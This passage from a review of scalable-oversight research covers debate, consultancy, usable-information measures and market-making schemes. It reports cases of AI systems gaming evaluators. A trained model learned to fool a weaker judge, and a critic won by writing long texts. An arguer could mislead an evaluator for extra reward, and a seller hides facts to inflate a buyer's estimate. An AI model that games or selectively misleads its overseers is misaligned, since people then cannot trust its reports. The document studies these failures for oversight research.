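The comparison with consultancy depends heavily on giving the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been just as accurate without weighing any evidence. On these tasks, judges were more accurate with a consultant that chose its own answer than in debates where one debater chose its answer, but they agreed with the consultant far too readily when it was wrong.

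A judge of a debate about a science-fiction story begins with almost no opinion. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's first reported probability was between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with skeptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge specific factual claims. GPT-4o argued the cases with access to reference sources.

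Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The fall came from participants with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy in consultancies dropped from 63.4% to 55.9%. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 52 of their 227 sessions and did the reverse in about 35. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, even if we treat each participant's sessions as independent. An ideal judge who knew how the consultant worked would not lose accuracy on average by listening, so if the drop is real, it is a loss from judgment.

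Consultants persuaded judges more often when the consultants were right. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when a correct consultant contradicted them, while judges who were right switched 51% of the time when an incorrect consultant contradicted them.

The Brier scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the consultancy judges' stated confidence, read as a probability, did worse than no information. Someone who copied their answers and always reported 60% would have scored 0.24, so the loss from judgment was at least 0.095. The same calculation for debate gives 0.021. Some of this may come from the scale, which ran from "not confident" at 0 to "confident" at 100. Some participants gave their chosen answer less than 40, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers.

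GPT-4o also judged in these experiments. Its accuracy was 69.8% after a debate, and 78.5% when it was told to imitate a participant described in its instructions and the debaters knew the description too. It may have remembered some of the answers, so these scores don't show that it evaluated the debates better than people did. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

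*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested prior beliefs, but its debaters had no private documents and relied on what the model had learned in training. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after a consultancy. Without verified quotations, the judges had to decide which factual claims to believe as well as what followed from them.

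### Chosen and random pieces of an image

The choice of evidence is easier to separate from its use when the evidence is a picture. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a small neural network that had to name the digit. In a 2026 version, the judge saw 4 of the image's 36 squares and named 60.6% of the digits correctly when the squares were random. A similar network that saw the whole image named 99.2% correctly.

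The first judge in the 2026 experiments had learned only from random squares. Against this judge, a consultant who searched harder for persuasive squares defended the wrong answer more often. Across six sets of images, the share of right answers was 3 to 23 percentage points lower than the share obtained by averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four squares. With two debaters, the share stayed within about 4 points of that average. The opponent mostly stopped the first debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes. At best, debate improved on random evidence by less than 3 points.

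The researchers then trained judges on squares chosen by consultants and debaters. Each judge still had to name the digit from four squares without being shown which answer anyone was defending. Accuracy rose to 95.8% with a consultant and 92.3% with two debaters who revealed two squares each. Part of the rise came from better squares, because the consultants and debaters adapted to the judge during its training. Information about how the squares had been chosen also helped, since a judge that was not shown which debater had revealed which square reached only 87.0%.

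Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy once the judge understood how the evidence came to be revealed. This may not hold for documents, because a judge can learn a good deal about a digit from four random squares of its image, but a few random lines from a story would seldom answer a question about its plot.

### Measuring the best verdict on each transcript

None of the hidden-text studies estimated the best verdict that each transcript allowed. Much of the material needed to do so is public, because Michael and colleagues released their debates and Rahman and colleagues released their data.

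The easiest test requires no new readers. The judges of the science-fiction debates reported a probability on every turn, so we can compare how much their beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell, as Augenblick and Rabin do. This comparison requires starting beliefs that are right on average. These debates meet that requirement because each answer was equally likely to be right and nearly all judges began close to 50%.

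To estimate the best verdict itself, we would need fresh readers who don't know the story. Each would receive a transcript as the judge last saw it, along with the rules of the debate, and report a probability. We would first have to delete the judge's probabilities and any remark that showed which way the judge leaned. Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last question for this reason when they used the same debates to train a model. AI models could serve as readers too, but the stories are in the public domain and may be in their training data, so each model should also answer the questions without a transcript.

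The next step is to combine the readers' reports using a formula fitted to some stories and score the result on others. Splitting by story matters because several debates often concern the same story. The original judges' loss from judgment is at least as large as any improvement on their score. With 154 debates, the test could reliably detect an average difference in Brier score of about 0.045, assuming the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across debates.

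Other readers could receive the whole story, and their improvement over the transcript readers would estimate the value of the missing evidence. A smaller experiment could use only the roughly eleven debates in which the honest debater reportedly left out an important passage. We would add the passage to the transcript and see whether it changed fresh readers' verdicts. For the roughly nine debates in which the judge reportedly overlooked a clear argument, we would leave the transcript unchanged and count how many readers noticed the argument without being told which answer was right.

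## Debates in which the judge sees everything but may be unable to check it

A judge of the science-fiction debates could go wrong because nobody quoted the right passage. A judge who sees a whole problem and a proposed answer, such as a program, a proof or the solution to a logic puzzle, has everything that determines whether the answer is correct. The best verdict pF is therefore always 0 or 1. Because no evidence is missing and no uncertainty remains, the three-part split counts the judge's entire Brier score as poor judgment.

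Suppose half of a set of AI-written programs are wrong, and a judge who reports a 50% chance of error for each one gets a score of 0.25. Blaming the whole score on poor judgment seems fair if the judge never opened the programs, but not if checking one by hand takes a month and the judge had an hour. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to replace the judge or provide help.

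The strict standard also makes debate look useless, because an ideal reader knows the answer on seeing the program, so I(Y; critique | F) is zero whatever the critic writes. A real judge may still badly need the critic to suggest trying the program with n = 0.

### Information that a limited judge can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the ordinary measure, the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone without that power.

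The definition starts with a set V of prediction rules, the "predictive family". Each rule turns the evidence into probabilities for the possible answers, and also gives probabilities when there is no evidence. The family must allow the reader to ignore the evidence, so if one of its rules ever reports 70%, another must report 70% in every case. Write f[F](Y) for the probability that rule f gives to the true answer after seeing F. The best average logarithmic score within the family is

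HV(Y | F) = minimum over f in V of E[−log₂ f[F](Y)]

and the usable information is the improvement over the best score without evidence:

IV(F → Y) = HV(Y) − HV(Y | F)

If V contains every possible rule, these are the ordinary entropy and mutual information.

In the earlier example, half of the programs are wrong. Suppose each test input exposes 30% of the wrong programs, independently of the other inputs, and the judge checks a program by tracing what it does with an input. A program that fails is certainly wrong, while one that passes a single test is correct with probability 0.5/0.85, or 59%.

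| What the judge can do | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Trace one input | 0.17 bits |
| Trace five inputs | 0.65 bits |
| Trace one input, chosen by a critic who always finds a failing input if there is one | 1 bit |

In every row, the program contains one bit of information about whether it is correct. The critic adds nothing to that total but adds 0.83 bits that the judge can use. A critic who chose inputs no better than the judge does would add neither total nor usable information. *REV* (2022) grades written explanations with a conditional form of this measure of usable information, so that an explanation gets no credit for merely restating the answer.

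Usable information also lets us divide the judge's loss. When the evidence settles the answer,

E[logarithmic score] = HV(Y | F) + (E[logarithmic score] − HV(Y | F))

The first term is the loss that even the best rule in the family V would suffer. The second is the loss that a judge with these abilities could have avoided, and it can't be negative if the judge's own rule belongs to V. A judge who could trace one input but always reports 50% has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.83 bits were unavoidable and 0.17 were avoidable.

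The result depends on which family of rules we choose as V. The strict standard applies again if V contains every rule, while almost any judge looks blameless if V contains only the judge's own habits and rules that ignore the evidence. For an AI judge, a sensible choice is the same model under any instructions, with a stated amount of reasoning. For a person, it might be people with similar training and the same amount of time. Whoever reports the result has to say which family they used.

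Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-usable information by training one copy of a model on the evidence and another on blank inputs, then comparing their logarithmic scores on new cases. Four language models extracted different amounts of information from the same sentence pairs. They also calculated the gain for each item, and some of the items with the lowest values had wrong labels. The estimate needs enough data for the model family, since Xu and colleagues proved a bound on its error that grows with the family's complexity and shrinks with the number of cases.

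*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. One example is a good pseudorandom number generator. A short program produces all its output, but the output looks random to an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the secret starting value.

### Five pairs of models

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested debate under these conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and must produce exactly the right grid of colors. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge always saw the problem and the answer, in one of four formats:

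- **Answer only.** The judge gets no arguments.
- **Consultancy.** The proposer defends its answer over two rounds.
- **Opening-only debate.** A critic, which is another copy of the stronger model, says whether it agrees with the answer and why.
- **Debate.** The proposer and the critic both argue for two rounds.

The proposer argued for its own answer and the critic was free to agree. Neither had to defend an assigned position, so consultancy was not weakened by forced lying as it had been in the hidden-text studies.

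The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for correct answers and the F1 score for incorrect ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The first column of numbers below gives debate's gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, with 95% intervals. The others give the percentage of wrong verdicts. The last column, calculated from the critics' error rates, gives the percentage a judge would get wrong by copying the critic.

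| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Copying the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
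| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% |

Debate helped clearly in the first three pairings. In the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 judging without any arguments rejected correct answers in 21% of cases and accepted incorrect ones in 16%. Hearing only the proposer's defense helped it recognize good solutions, reducing wrong rejections to 2.5%, but also made bad solutions more convincing, raising wrong acceptances to 28%. With a critic, wrong acceptances fell to 18.5% and wrong rejections stayed rare.

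Nearly all of this effect came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after that statement alone as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

### Whether the judge checked or copied

The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage can't explain why debate worked in only three. Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of the judge who saw only the answer. This gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairings, slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smallest judge. The critics in those last two pairings were like a critic in the program example who chooses test inputs about as well as the judge could.

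The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. An AI reviewer read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts, whatever the format. For gpt-oss-20B the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. With only the opening statements, the rate fell from 67% without a critic to 16% with one for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

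The error rates alone are not evidence that the successful judges checked anything, because a judge who simply adopted the critic's opinion would have done about as well (see the last column of the table). The evidence that they checked therefore comes from the AI reviewer's readings, which no person has yet compared with their own readings. Oddly, gpt-oss-20B made no more errors when it checked less. Perhaps its checks had seldom changed its verdict, or agreeing with the debaters worked equally well.

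Two of the transcripts show the difference. In the first, the task was to construct a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The proposer's program reported that the task was impossible only if s was less than n. The true minimum is 2n − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the root. Working alone, the judge traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, drew up a table of ticks and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have reported that the task was impossible, and the judge rejected it.

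The program in the other transcript starts with m = 1, doubles m until it is at least n, and prints 4m. If n is 0, the loop never runs and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic named this case and gave the right answer, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table in which the program printed 1 for n = 0 because of a special rule that the program doesn't contain. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

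By the strict standard, the lone judge of the tree program and the judge of the n = 0 program made the same kind of error, but they differed in how much usable information they had. The first judge could do the decisive check once it knew where to look, but finding the place was hard. The second had the place in front of it and only needed to trace three short lines. Any reasonable family of judges includes one that would have traced them, so the second judge's loss was avoidable.

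### How much the judge and the instructions matter

Elasky and colleagues also gave the first pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge and tried simpler instructions. With the same answers and speeches, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
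| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The 35B judge gained about 0.085 on the answer alone when its instructions were simplified, so at least that much of its original shortfall was avoidable. The original instructions told it to distrust the proposer and look for a concrete failure, and it sometimes invented one. In one case it rejected a correct program for a bug that the preceding line of code prevents. The simpler wording cuts debate's 14-point gain in half. Using the stronger judge as well reduces the gain to 2 points, which is within the range of chance. But the simpler wording made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because the model produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

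*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise found that the best format depends on the judge. It compared debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

The explanation based on the critic's advantage remains a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because it rests on only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate's success would, by chance, rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. Both of their conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether meeting only one would have been enough. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes the critic's advantage difficult to separate from general ability.

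The assumption that the judge sees everything can also be wrong. The team's automated review of BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the hidden test required nine. A judge who approved a ten-day series had read the evidence correctly but had not seen the test. In earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team attributes the difference to faults in the tasks and tests.

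Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report a different problem in mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on recently published olympiad problems, so a critic could correctly fault a step even when the final answer was correct. The researchers suggest grading each step instead of the final answer. Before relying on debate for a new kind of task, they recommend comparing the critic with the lone judge on a small labeled sample and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what it is told.

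None of this work trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did so in the mathematics experiment from the first section, in which a model learned to fool a weaker judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. But in early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped.

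### People who think the AI knows more

Human judges face the same choice between checking and deferring. For *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

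GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants ended up right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

Deferring can be reasonable. Someone who knows no Lojban and has no useful way to check should report about 75%. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is harder to defend, because an ideal judge who starts from the right level never becomes more confident in wrong answers on average. For example, if a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five, confidence should rise from 75% to 79% when the search finds nothing and drop to zero when it finds the error. Average confidence in wrong answers should then fall to about 63%. Some participants may have started too low,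 which would excuse part of the rise, and GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers. But one participant said "I had no choice", and several wrote that they had trusted the AI more because nothing they found contradicted it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the model when they don't. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 60% of the rest, this strategy scores 76% without the person ever finding a flaw in the model's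 reasoning. It stops working as oversight once the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers.

### When a little checking makes things worse

A 2026 experiment gave AI judges a limited way to check claims. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using a description that the judges could not see. The judges could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. Although the description was hidden, every judge read the same 318 transcripts, so the experiment shows what judges do with a few extra facts.

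| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% wrong | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% wrong | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges made more errors with up to five checks than with none, which is again a loss from judgment. The smaller judge's most common new mistake was confirming a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater. The larger judge more often checked a roughly true statement from the honest debater and was told it was false. Some of those replies were wrong because the checking model answered "no" when the description didn't address the statement. A better checking model might remove much of the larger judge's loss. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no errors in 39 debates, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%.

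### Building in an allowance for human error

One response is to give people checks small enough to do reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes when this works. Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person can't feasibly redo the multiplication, but they can run a much shorter randomized test that accepts a wrong product at most half the time. Five independent tests accept a wrong product at most 1 time in 32. However, adding tests also rejects more correct products. If the person mistakenly fails a correct product on 2% of tests, five tests reject about 10% of correct products, and twenty reject about a third. The proofs assume a human error rate, which someone has to measure separately for each task.

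Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that tolerates some human errors even if nobody knows which answers are wrong. He assumes people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions, and whenever the human judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with his own. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold no matter which answers were wrong, up to a fraction ε of them.

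Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark ten. An argument that depends on one answer fails, because Bob marks that question. An argument that relies on the majority of 21 answers, all favorable, survives because 11 still favor it after Bob reverses ten. To keep Bob consistent, Irving would freeze a copy of him before the debate and ask the copy which questions it marks. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it marks too many. The copy would have to work out its whole strategy in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

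The fraction also depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters could steer every debate toward that 1%. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. He also worried that the questions bearing on any one claim may be such a small share of the total that Bob could mark them all. On the first point, Irving replied that a larger or more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers, and the disagreements give some idea of the error rate, though not of mistakes that both groups share. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making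 progress on useful work and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It would set ε by how much error the system can tolerate, and people might make more errors than that.

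## Markets that pay for moving an evaluator's estimate

A debater tries to win the judge over to a particular answer. In market making, neither AI model has an answer to defend. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure that Evan Hubinger described in *AI safety via market making* works like this, with one model as the predictor and the other as the arguer:

1. The predictor states the probability it expects the evaluator to give at the end.
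2. The arguer, which can consult the predictor, writes whatever argument it expects to change that probability most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The further the prediction moves, the more the arguer earns.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.
5. The evaluator reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The predictor's score depends on how close each of its predictions came to that number.

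After training, the developers discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which should be able to estimate immediately what the evaluator would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

Suppose the claim is that the report on the bridge repair is sound, and the predictor starts at 85%. The arguer points out that the bolts passed their strength test six days before they arrived. The prediction drops to 15%, which earns the arguer 70 points. The arguer then suggests that the manufacturer tested the bolts before shipping them, and the prediction climbs to 60%, which earns another 45. The arguer gets those 45 points even if the manufacturer never tested the bolts, provided the predictor expects the evaluator to believe the suggestion. If a page of the report shows the test took place at the bridge, the arguer can earn still more by quoting that page next.

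The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being bet on. Shares that pay $1 if the event happens cost 60 cents, and shares that pay $1 if it doesn't cost 40 cents. A trader with $60 who can raise the event's probability to 80% should buy 100 "yes" shares, which will be worth $80 on average. A trader with the same $60 who can lower it to 30% should buy 150 "no" shares, which will be worth $105 on average. If people who can influence the event are trading and the price stays at 60 cents, probably none of them can change the probability much. Hubinger replaces the traders' actions with arguments and the event's probability with the evaluator's opinion.

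The scheme needs an arguer that considers only its next reward. Hubinger warns that an arguer that plans ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces over several rounds, or by misleading the evaluator first and correcting the mistake later. Moving the prediction from 50% to 10% and then to 90% covers 120 points, while moving it straight to 90% covers 40. Hubinger expects it to be easier to check that a model isn't planning several steps ahead at all than to check how far ahead it plans.

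### Right about the evaluator, wrong about the world

A commenter on *AI safety via market making* proposed a test case in which 60 of 100 fair coins have landed heads. The predictor and the arguer can see all the coins, but the evaluator has time to look at only ten and assumes that half of the others are heads. If six of the ten are heads, the evaluator's estimate is 6 + 45 = 51. A perfect predictor therefore answers 51, and training would penalize it for answering 60, the true number. If the arguer picked the ten coins at random, 51 is also the best estimate the evaluator could make from them, so the error comes entirely from missing evidence.

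Training also teaches the predictor to copy the evaluator's poor judgment. If the evaluator is the overconfident judge of flagged programs, the predictor learns to give the judge's answer of 70%. A predictor that gave the correct answer of 40% would have a better Brier score against the truth but would do worse in training.

Let m be the prediction, p* the evaluator's final probability and Y the truth. Then

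Y − m = (Y − p*) + (p* − m)

The predictor's training reduces only the last gap. If training removes that gap completely, the predictor has the same Brier score as the evaluator, including the evaluator's losses from missing evidence and from judgment.

Only the arguments can bring p* closer to the truth. Hubinger hopes they will do this better than debate, because the evaluator should eventually consider every potentially convincing argument, not just the best case for each of two positions. He also suggests letting the arguer question earlier copies of itself, so that it can earn a reward by exposing its own lies. But he accepts that a false argument may remain more convincing than any true one, even after the evaluator has heard every reply.

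Predictions can also stop changing for bad reasons. One commenter imagined an opening argument that persuades the evaluator to read nothing further. Another imagined asking an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People still haven't settled that question, so that person's opinion after a few rounds would have depended largely on background and temperament.

In other cases the predictions may never settle. Each newly revealed coin changes the evaluator's estimate by half a head, so the arguer can earn something by revealing another whenever the predictor hasn't already allowed for it. The commenter argued that the arguer would therefore do best to be unpredictable. Hubinger replied that an arguer who reasoned this way would be planning ahead in the sense he wants to rule out. They did not agree on whether training could reliably produce an arguer that doesn't plan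 ahead in this way.

A related objection is that the evaluator may be unable to check claims that a debate would let it check. Suppose the evaluator has to find the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, the debaters can halve a disputed sum about ten times to reach a pair of numbers the judge can add. In market making, the evaluator has no reason to trust a claimed subtotal and would need about a thousand steps. Hubinger's solution is to let the arguer cite the predictor's answers for the two halves. This works for sums because each half is an easier question, down to single numbers anyone can check. When questions don't break down into easier ones like this, the predictor's mistakes could support one another. For example, the arguer could cite "2 + 5 = 8" to support "8 − 5 = 2", and vice versa.

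### One model in both roles

Gho and colleagues tested a simplified version on 16 models: five from OpenAI, seven from the Qwen3 family and four from the Llama 3 family. One copy of a model, the market maker, answered a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, the trader, wrote one sentence meant to raise or lower that probability as much as possible, and the market maker then answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose definition of stability, because probabilities of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60 would meet it even though they cross from "no" to "yes" and are still rising.

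The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; Scruples, which contains everyday dilemmas from online advice forums; CommonsenseQA 2.0; and two parts of the ETHICS dataset. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and last answers.

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: commonsense | ETHICS: justice |
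|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

(The −0.3 is recalculated from the results for each model. The published average of −1.0 appears to leave out GPT-4.1 nano.)

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other 22. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about justice. The largest fall was 3.5 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on moral common sense. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models got worse on four of the five datasets. Gho and colleagues report no margins of error, so many of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

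By the definitions used here, the improvement is a reduction in the loss from judgment, because it can't come from new evidence. The trader was a copy of the market maker and had no document that the market maker lacked, so its arguments could only draw attention to things the model already knew. But the arguments may not have caused the improvement, because the experiment had no control in which the model reconsidered its answer without seeing them.

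The experiment also left out much of Hubinger's design. Nobody trained either copy, so the rewards existed only as an instruction to the trader. The prompt told the trader not to make up information, which removed the risk that most needs testing. Because there was no separate evaluator, the results don't show how well one model can predict another's final belief.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but the comparison is too poorly documented to rely on. They don't describe the debate format or the judge, and they give no table of results. They call market making consistently superior in the discussion but "equivalent or superior" in the conclusion, where they add that debate sometimes produced larger gains.

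### A seller who tells half the story

An arguer can mislead an evaluator without lying. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh showed this with the probabilities used in the flagged-programs example. Suppose a seller of information knows that a checker flagged a program and that the checker often raises false alarms on programs of that type. Revealing both facts moves the buyer's estimate from the overall bug rate of 0.1 to the correct figure of 0.2, but revealing only the flag moves it to 0.4.

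If the buyer pays for the apparent improvement in the estimate, the seller earns more by hiding the type. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh measure the improvement as ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the flag alone and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for both facts. These are the gains in the logarithmic score if the program has a bug, which the buyer doesn't know. Averaged over the buyer's beliefs, the gains are 0.31 and 0.04, so the incentive to hide the type is even stronger.

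The buyer has reasoned correctly, because 40% of flagged programs do have bugs. Yet the true fact the buyer paid for made the estimate for this program worse, moving it from 0.1 to 0.4, which is further from 0.2. The estimate's error now adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, up from 0.01. Only a buyer who allowed for the seller's choice of what to reveal could have avoided this.

### Inspecting information before paying for it

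Buyers of information also can't tell what it is worth until they have read it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, proposed sending an AI agent that reads the material, decides whether to buy it and forgets whatever it doesn't buy. In a simulated market built from 725 research papers, agents that could read the passages on offer, and not just the titles, were more likely to buy only the passage that best answered their question. The increase was about 18% for Llama 2, 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5.

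Reading an offer doesn't help if it omits the important fact. An agent that inspects the flag still doesn't learn the type of program. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore allow what they call recursive inspection, in which the agent can go back to the market for information about the offer before deciding. Someone else could then sell it information about the program's type. The agent can also buy information about that second offer, and so on to a fixed depth.

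The agent has to remember all the information it buys, including what it buys to assess another offer. Suppose someone is choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic. While deciding whether to buy it, the agent learns from another seller that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used this second fact only to assess the first offer and then forgot it, the person would eat the rice, although boiled legumes are healthier.

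Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a perfectly rational buyer who does not yet know the offers would expect recursive inspection to do at least as well as any other procedure of the same depth that uses only purchased information. The buyer may still pay for information that turns out not to matter. The proof assumes ideal reasoning, so it does not cover a buyer who misreads what it has bought. The researchers have built a working server for such a market but have not reported an experiment with it.

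### Paying for each argument at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a related scheme for training AI models, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of the same model take turns adding information. When they have finished, the evaluator rewards each contribution according to how much it seems to have helped, given everything that came later.

In the example, suppose the first copy reveals the flag and the second reveals the type, so that the evaluator ends at 0.2. The first copy loses 0.047 on the logarithmic score, because moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 was a mistake when judged by that final belief. The second copy earns 0.092 for the correction. The first copy would have earned 0.044 by revealing both facts itself, so it no longer gains by hiding the type.

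They proved that, if every copy plays its best strategy, the first one gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, so the others stay silent. But this may not be the most useful information. Suppose a true claim has a cheap, misleading rebuttal that is very expensive to answer. The first copy won't make the claim, because it expects to lose the exchange. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the resulting loss never exceeds the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't proved this.

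*Evidence Markets*, a theoretical paper by Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), proposes paying traders directly for evidence as well as for their probabilities. Its main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at some task, where the evidence consists of test questions with answers. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more questions correctly. A trader might want to withhold questions that hurt a favored model, but Hossain and colleagues proved that, under their payment rule, withholding evidence can raise a trader's expected payment by only a small amount. The market can't penalize traders for lacking relevant evidence that none of them had, because only submitted evidence affects the result.

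### Scoring the protocol by whom it rewards

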